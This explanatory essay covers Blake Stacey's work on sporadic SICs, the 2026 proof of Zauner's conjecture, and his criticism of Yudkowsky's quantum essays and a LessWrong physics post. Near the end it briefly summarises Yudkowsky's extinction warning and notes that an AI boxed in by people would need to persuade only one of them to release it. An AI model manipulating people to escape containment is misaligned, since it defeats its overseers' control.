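Stacey calls the SICs in dimensions 2 and 3, and one type in dimension 8 known as the Hoggar lines, "sporadic SICs". They differ from other SICs in their arithmetic. In a dimension d above 3, the coordinates of a typical SIC involve the square root of (d+1)(d−3). In dimension 7 this is √32, or 4√2, and the simple example in *Real Fiducial Vectors Only Exist in Dimensions d ≡ 3 (mod 4)* (Van Loo and Oggier, 2026) contains √2. In dimension 8 it is √45, or 3√5, so a typical SIC would involve √5, but the Hoggar lines need only whole numbers and i, the square root of −1.

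They also have more symmetry than the definition requires. Each of the three dimensions has a SIC whose symmetries can carry any ordered pair of its states to any other. The physicist Huangjun Zhu proved that no other dimension has such a SIC. In *Sporadic SICs and the Normed Division Algebras* (2017), Stacey connected these symmetries to the complex numbers, the quaternions and the octonions, number systems with one, three and seven imaginary units.

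The SIC in dimension 3 has nine states, starting from (0, 1, −1)/√2. Shifting the entries by one place gives (−1, 0, 1)/√2, and the overlap of the two is (−1/2)² = 1/4, as the definition requires. The remaining states come from further shifts and from multiplying the entries by cube roots of 1. Exactly 24 symmetries of the set leave the first state unchanged. The quaternions have a natural system of "integers", the Hurwitz integers, and exactly 24 of them have size 1. The 24 symmetries have the same multiplication table as these 24 numbers. The complex numbers play a similar part for the qubit SIC, and the octonions for the Hoggar lines. These correspondences are mathematically exact, but no physical prediction follows from them.

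The Hoggar lines are 64 states of three qubits. One of them, before scaling, is

(−1+2i, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1),

and the rest come from applying the 64 combinations of the identity and the three spin matrices to the three qubits. Some combinations simply reverse the signs of four entries. If the first entry keeps its sign, the original vector and the new one have the product (5 + 3 − 4)/12 = 1/3, and squaring it gives the required overlap of 1/9.

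Stacey used these states to examine a Bell inequality due to the physicist David Mermin. Three people each hold a qubit and measure its spin along x or y, recording +1 or −1. They multiply their three results, average over many runs and compute

B = ⟨XXX⟩ − ⟨XYY⟩ − ⟨YXY⟩ − ⟨YYX⟩.

If every qubit had a fixed answer to both questions, each set of answers would make this combination +2 or −2, so B would lie between −2 and +2. For a state called GHZ, quantum theory predicts B = 4.

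Stacey wrote the GHZ state as a list of 64 probabilities for the Hoggar SIC. He then supposed, for argument's sake, that the qubits were already in one of the 64 SIC states and that the list described Alice's ignorance of which. By the law of total probability, each of the four terms, taken with its sign, contributes 1/9, so the total is 4/9, well inside Mermin's limits. In the Born rule, the subtracted part cancels for these measurements, leaving the factor d + 1 = 9, which raises the total from 4/9 to 4. The GHZ state therefore passes the Bell limit because of a factor that the Born rule has and the classical law lacks.

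He answers no to the question in his title, saying that the outcome of a SIC measurement isn't a property that existed before the measurement. The calculation illustrates this, but its result had to be 4 because the SIC formula is the Born rule in another notation. A different reference measurement would have given different intermediate numbers but the same total. Mermin's argument is still what rules out local hidden variables, and it doesn't rule out hidden variables that influence each other at a distance.

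Stacey collected this material in a short textbook, *A First Course in the Sporadic SICs* (Springer, 2021). It has exercises for graduate students and advanced undergraduates, and it uses the sporadic SICs to introduce Bell-type arguments and some exceptional objects in pure mathematics, including the integers of the octonions and the Leech lattice, an extremely dense packing of spheres in 24 dimensions. *How Stark units enter SIC overlaps* (2026), a paper on the number theory that eventually settled the main question about SICs, cites the book.

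### Do they exist in every dimension?

They do. Gerhard Zauner conjectured as much in his 1999 doctoral thesis, and a proof was complete in October 2026.

Until then the evidence had come one dimension at a time. Fuchs, Michael Hoang and Stacey (2017) reviewed it in *The SIC Question*, which Van Loo and Oggier still recommend as an overview. Researchers had by then used computers to find numerical solutions in every dimension up to 151, and Fuchs, Hoang and Stacey had calculated those from 122 upwards with code by the physicist Andrew Scott. Numerical solutions are accurate to many decimal places but don't prove that an exact solution exists. *A Conjecture on Almost Flat SIC-POVMs* (Bengtsson and Grassl, 2025) reports that, as of December 2025, researchers had exact solutions for every dimension up to 57 but no general proof. In January 2026, Joka presented a proof based on symplectic geometry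 in *Symmetric Informationally Complete Positive Operator Valued Measure and Zauner's conjecture*, but the specialists who finished the problem that autumn had continued to treat the problem as open.

Their approach uses number theory and follows a method that Marcus Appleby, Steven Flammia and Gene Kopp laid out in 2025. For each dimension d above 3, they start from numbers of the form a + b√D, where a and b are fractions and D is (d+1)(d−3). They use a special function to calculate a set of real numbers, which they assemble into a "ghost SIC". A ghost obeys the same kind of algebraic equations as a SIC, but its matrices can't represent quantum states. To turn it into a genuine SIC, they replace √D with −√D throughout. This swap keeps true equations true, just as −√2 solves x² = 2 as well as √2 does. It should also convert the ghost's real numbers into complex numbers of size 1, which would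 make all the overlaps equal, as a SIC requires.

The plan still lacked proofs that the ghosts obey their equations and that the swap has the predicted effect. In *Real quadratic fields and finite quantum dilogarithms I* (September 2026), Radchenko and Wheeler proved the identity behind the equations and wrote out the argument for the principal case. Appleby, Flammia and Kopp extended it to all cases in *The twisted convolution identity and ghost r-SICs from finite quantum dilogarithms* (30 September 2026). They pointed out that the swap's effect was still unproven. It depended on the Stark conjectures, which concern special numbers in these same number systems.

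The day before, an independent researcher named Imran Zaidi had written to Radchenko and Wheeler. He had used language models to prove some of what remained of the Stark conjectures, and with it Zauner's conjecture in many even dimensions. His proof seemed correct to them but was hard to check, so they had a language model write a separate one. The model produced a first version on 30 September. They checked and edited it, then released *Stark Units for Real Quadratic Fields and Reciprocity Laws* (2026) on 4 October. The paper proves how the numbers behave under the swap, including the step that Zauner's conjecture needs.

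Eight days later, Van Loo and Oggier wrote that the combined results prove the conjecture. *Conference signals* (2026) also mentions the newly announced solution. In November, DiCapua still assumed the Stark conjecture in *Shimura Reciprocity for Real Quadratic Fields* (2026), but did not object to the proof.

Stacey had no part in this last stage, though the answer mattered a good deal to him and his collaborators. If some dimension had turned out to have no SIC, QBists could still have written the Born rule in terms of probabilities alone, because, as Stacey notes, MICs exist in every dimension. But they would no longer have had a single simple formula for all dimensions. In the dimension without a SIC, no measurement could have reached the minimum distance in the 2020 theorem, and the best available rule might have been complicated and specific to that dimension.

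The project of rebuilding quantum theory from the urgleichung would have been damaged most. Fuchs and Schack hoped to take that equation as a basic postulate and derive the rest of the theory from it, which can't work in a dimension where the measurement it refers to doesn't exist. QBism's claims that probabilities and measurement outcomes are personal don't depend on SICs, so they would have been unaffected and they gain no support from the proof.

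## How did he become a critic of the rationalist community, and do his objections hold?

LessWrong is a community blog about how to reason better. *LessWrong*, an article on a wiki critical of the blog, traces the community's ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many members share his interest in artificial intelligence and in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. The community's ideas overlap with Stacey's field because Yudkowsky based one of his main arguments about reasoning on quantum mechanics.

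### Yudkowsky's quantum essays

In 2008, before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky was one of the main writers on the blog Overcoming Bias. The blogger nameandnature (2008) described the blog's purpose as helping people recognise and work around systematic mistakes in their thinking. On 9 April that year, Yudkowsky began a long series of essays on quantum physics. In his guide to the series, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, he writes that the many-worlds interpretation "wins outright given the current state of evidence".

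Yudkowsky explained one of his motives in *The Dilemma*, an essay of 13 May 2008. Scientists expect a new theory to make a new prediction that tests confirm. Many worlds makes no new testable predictions, so physicists who decline to adopt it are following the rules of science. Yudkowsky thought those rules were flawed. He argued that a Bayesian should also weigh how simple each theory is, which one could measure by writing each as a computer program and counting the lines. A theory in which the quantum state collapses needs extra lines to describe the collapse.

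The formal version of this idea, Solomonoff induction, gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. If collapse takes 10 more bits to write down than many worlds, it starts out 1,024 times less probable. By Bayes' rule, evidence can change that ratio only if the two theories give the evidence different probabilities, so the ratio stays at 1,024 if their predictions always agree.

One commenter objected that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that there is no neutral way to choose one. More seriously, Yudkowsky compares only two kinds of theory, and both treat the quantum state as real. QBists don't, so their theory needs no extra lines of code for a physical collapse and has no branches. Another commenter advised Yudkowsky to read Caves, Fuchs and Schack, "the most radical Bayesians I know", who all reject many worlds. Someone who shares their view can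 be a Bayesian without facing Yudkowsky's choice between science and Bayes.

Readers on LessWrong have made similar complaints. In *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*, Porter pointed out that the essays don't address a whole class of interpretations. Another reader accused Porter of hiding his real objection, a belief that quantum effects underlie consciousness, but the essays do omit those interpretations, whatever his motive. A critic commenting on *Why Quantum* wrote that many worlds had no relativistic formulation and no derivation of the Born rule's probabilities. DeBrota and Stacey later made the same complaint about the probabilities.

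The essays have held up better as an introduction to physics. Their defenders say many readers with graduate training in physics have checked them and found no significant factual errors. One defender offered to bet that nobody could find a simple error that Yudkowsky or his readers had not already addressed. Some critics agree that the basic physics is sound and object only to the advocacy for many worlds. Others call most of the series wrong, and single out an essay based on Julian Barbour's theory that time is not fundamental.

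The defenders are probably right about the introductory material, but someone can explain the equations correctly and still be overconfident about what they mean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has taught quantum information for many years, is more cautious. In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, he accepts the label "Many-Worlder" only in the sense that he considers Everett's picture the best aid for most students.

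### From science blogging to awful.systems

In August 2008, Stacey's blog, Science After Sunclipse, joined a network of science blogs, as *Welcome the new Scibling* (2008) announced. This doesn't show that he was reading Yudkowsky at the time. The dated record of his criticism begins in 2024, with posts on awful.systems, a discussion site devoted to mocking the technology industry and the rationalist community.

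The posts come from an account named "blakestacey", which dates from about 2023. In autumn 2025 its owner mentioned a recent physics preprint of his own, which fits the paper on quantum measurements that Stacey released that September. This makes it likely, but not certain, that the account is his.

The poster gave no history of how he came to dislike the rationalists. His clearest reason, from 2024, is that they "just don't know any math and never call each other out" for it. He helps moderate the site, and in 2025 he reminded its users that it is not a debate club: "We are here to sneer, not to bicker". Its users therefore have little reason to state an opponent's case fairly or look for replies.

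Years earlier, without mentioning Stacey, Aaronson complained in *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* that people dismissed LessWrong's ideas because many of its members were privileged, socially awkward white men. He asked critics to debate the ideas instead. His objection applies to much of what appears on awful.systems, but not to the poster's longest criticism of LessWrong, which is about physics.

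### The gas in the box

The target was *Forget Everything (Statistical Mechanics Part 1)* (Bostock, 2024), a post of 23 April 2024 that tried to explain the behaviour of gases through information theory. Bostock's method is to take systems we know something about, let them interact, and then "forget as much as possible". If a particle is somewhere in one box and someone connects a second box of the same size, the particle could be in either, so we lose one bit of knowledge about its position. Bostock wrote that this explains why gases expand "without reference to anything except information theory".

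The main example is a box of length 1 with a sliding partition at position x. There are n_g green particles to the left of it and n_p pink ones to the right. The entropy of their positions is

H(x) = n_g log₂ x + n_p log₂(1 − x).

This is greatest when x = n_g/(n_g + n_p), which gives both sides the same number of particles per unit of volume. With 200 green particles and 100 pink ones, the partition settles at 2/3. If it started at 1/3, each green particle now has twice as much space and each pink one has half as much, so an observer has lost 200 bits of knowledge about the green particles and gained 100 about the pink ones. Bostock mistakenly calls the highest point of the curve a "minimum", which the poster didn't mention.

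He objected first to the claim about expansion. He wrote that forgetting which of two bottles holds orange juice and which holds vodka doesn't mix them into a screwdriver. He is right, because a probability distribution describes what someone knows, and it can spread out while the gas stays where it is, for instance behind a closed valve.

Gases spread because their molecules move, and even then expansion is not strictly guaranteed. UNLV's *Quasi-static free expansion* explains that Newtonian and quantum physics both allow a gas to stay in one compartment, but only under extraordinarily precise starting conditions. Bostock could reply that the method includes a step in which the systems interact. If we assume the motion, finding the state of greatest entropy is a standard way to work out where a system will settle, but the explanation then relies on more than information theory.

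The next objection concerns pressure. Bostock treats the number of particles per unit of volume as a stand-in for pressure, and says the partition stops when the two sides match. For an ideal gas, however,

P = nkT,

where n is the number of particles per unit of volume, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Equal densities give equal pressures only if the temperatures are equal too. Suppose the 200 green particles stay at 300 kelvin and the 100 pink ones at 600. The pressures balance where 200 × 300/x = 100 × 600/(1 − x), which puts the partition at 1/2. Bostock's formula still puts it at 2/3. The formula works when both gases have the same temperature, but the post doesn't state that condition.

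The poster traced a related problem to leaving out momentum. In statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, a full description of a particle includes both its position and its momentum, and temperature affects how widely the momenta are spread. The table shows how leaving out the momenta changes the entropy of an ideal gas of single atoms.

| Change to the gas | Change in position entropy, per atom | Change in full entropy, per atom |
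|---|---|---|
| Volume doubles, temperature constant | +1 bit | +1 bit |
| Temperature doubles, volume constant | 0 | +1.5 bits |
| Both double | +1 bit | +2.5 bits |

Bostock's calculation is right in the first row but leaves out the effect of heating in the other two. Topos Institute's *Compositional Thermostatics* (2021) avoids the problem by treating entropy as a function of energy, volume and the number of particles. If the two sides of the box can exchange energy as well as volume, total entropy is greatest when both sides have the same temperature and pressure. Bostock could have fixed the example this way without giving up the approach.

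### Where the critic went wrong

The poster also ridiculed the statement that a uniform distribution between 0 and x has an entropy of log₂ x. Because log₂ x is negative for every x between 0 and 1, he took the statement as a sign that the rationalists don't know any mathematics. Another awful.systems user replied that the statement is true for a continuous form of entropy.

That user was right. The probability density is 1/x everywhere in the interval, so

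h = −∫₀ˣ (1/x) log₂(1/x) du = log₂ x.

At x = 1/2 this gives −1 bit. The Shannon entropy of a coin can't be negative, because it is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn the result. The continuous version measures the distribution's spread relative to a chosen unit of length, and −1 bit means the particle's range is half a unit. If the box is 100 centimetres long and one measures in centimetres, the entropy for the same half is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Doubling the range adds 1 bit in either unit. Bostock uses only such differences, so the minus sign doesn't affect the argument, though a beginner would have needed an explanation.

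His remaining objection was to a comment that quantum mechanics is "not-at-all needed to make sense of stat mech", left beneath *Forget Everything (Statistical Mechanics Part 1)*. Bostock had not said this; the post asks readers to accept that energy comes in discrete units. The poster replied that without quantum mechanics one gets the thermal properties of gases wrong and concludes that magnets are impossible.

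Both of his examples are correct. In classical physics, each nitrogen molecule should contribute 7k/2 to the heat capacity of the gas at constant volume, including k from its vibration. The measured value at room temperature is close to 5k/2. As bshlgrs (2017) explains, molecules at that temperature usually lack the energy to leave their lowest vibrational state, so the vibration takes up almost no heat.

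The point about magnets is the Bohr–van Leeuwen theorem. In classical physics, a magnetic field enters the formula for a charged particle's energy only as a shift in the momentum. Statistical mechanics adds up the contributions of all possible momenta, and shifting every one of them leaves the total unchanged. The field therefore has no effect on a classical system in thermal equilibrium, and the system can't be magnetic.

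But the commenter was talking about what one needs to understand the subject's principles, and many of those principles have classical versions. In *What is Entropy* (2024), Baez teaches the entropy of an ideal gas with almost no quantum mechanics. He notes that Planck's constant still appears in the formula. It supplies a natural unit for position multiplied by momentum, as the centimetre did for length in the example above. Classical physics can predict changes in the gas's entropy, but it has no natural unit for the total.

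Another LessWrong reader made nearly the same correction as the poster, writing that discrete energies become hugely important for real systems. This counts against his charge that rationalists never correct each other's mathematics. But none of the commenters there pointed out the missing condition on temperature, so the charge has some basis in this case. Bostock has not replied to the poster beneath the article. One introductory post can't show what a whole community knows, and the quantum essays, with the corrections under them, suggest that its members vary widely in how much they know.

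### Fiction, extinction and chatbots

In the same 2024 discussion, the poster wrote that Yudkowsky had been praising Richard Feynman's books at least since *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his long work of fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry, but didn't seem to have inspired his fans to read Feynman's lectures on physics. The joke is fair when applied to the gas post, since reading a chapter of those lectures might have improved it, but it isn't a criticism of the novel.

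Yudkowsky is now best known for his warning about extinction. Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises it as the fear that an AI will surpass human abilities and kill everyone in pursuit of some strange goal. The poster says little about the steps of that argument. A 2026 comment on a magazine article about AI is probably but not certainly his, since its writer speaks as a physicist and criticises the same targets. The article said that researchers expect a powerful AI to win a contest of wills with a human. The commenter asked which researchers, and added that Yudkowsky isn't one. The commenter also complained that the article treated papers as established before they had passed peer review.

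Checking whether a paper has passed peer review is reasonable, but Yudkowsky's job title has no bearing on whether an AI could outwit people. The commenter also joked that Bartleby, Herman Melville's clerk who prefers not to do things, would refuse to let an AI out of its box. Some people would refuse, but an AI that could approach many people would need to persuade only one.

In 2024 the poster mocked a writer for asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, what academics think about whether people in rich countries are happier. The mockery was a little unfair, because the writer had admitted that the answer might be wrong, but the writer could have looked up existing research on the question.

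In 2025 he made his broadest accusation, writing that the entire field of AI and machine learning research "is corrupt". His evidence was the reviewing policies of two large conferences. NeurIPS allowed reviewers to use language models to understand concepts and check their own prose, as long as they didn't share the submitted paper. AAAI announced a trial in which an AI system would write one extra review of each paper in the first phase and later summarise the reviewers' discussion.

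Both policies give good reason to worry. A chatbot can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know the subject, and a field that evaluates its own products has an interest in trusting them. But NeurIPS listed language models alongside Wikipedia and human experts as aids, and left reviewers responsible for their reviews. AAAI kept its usual two-phase process and added the AI's contributions to it. Both conferences published their rules. The policies may be unwise, but they don't show that either conference is corrupt, let alone the whole field.

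That autumn he also dismissed the idea that AI would help mathematicians search their literature, because AI was so unreliable. The 2026 commenter was equally scornful of a businessman who said he used ChatGPT to reach the edge of what is known in quantum physics. Language models have since become much more useful in mathematics. Aaronson's *Archive for the 'Metaphysical Spouting' Category* describes a March 2026 document in which the computer scientist Donald Knuth set out a solution that Anthropic's model Claude had found to a graph theory problem.

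In Stacey's own area of research, language models helped Imran Zaidi and two specialists finish the proof that SICs exist in every dimension. This doesn't show that the businessman had learned any quantum physics, but there is no longer good reason to scorn the idea that a chatbot could help an outsider reach the edge of the subject.
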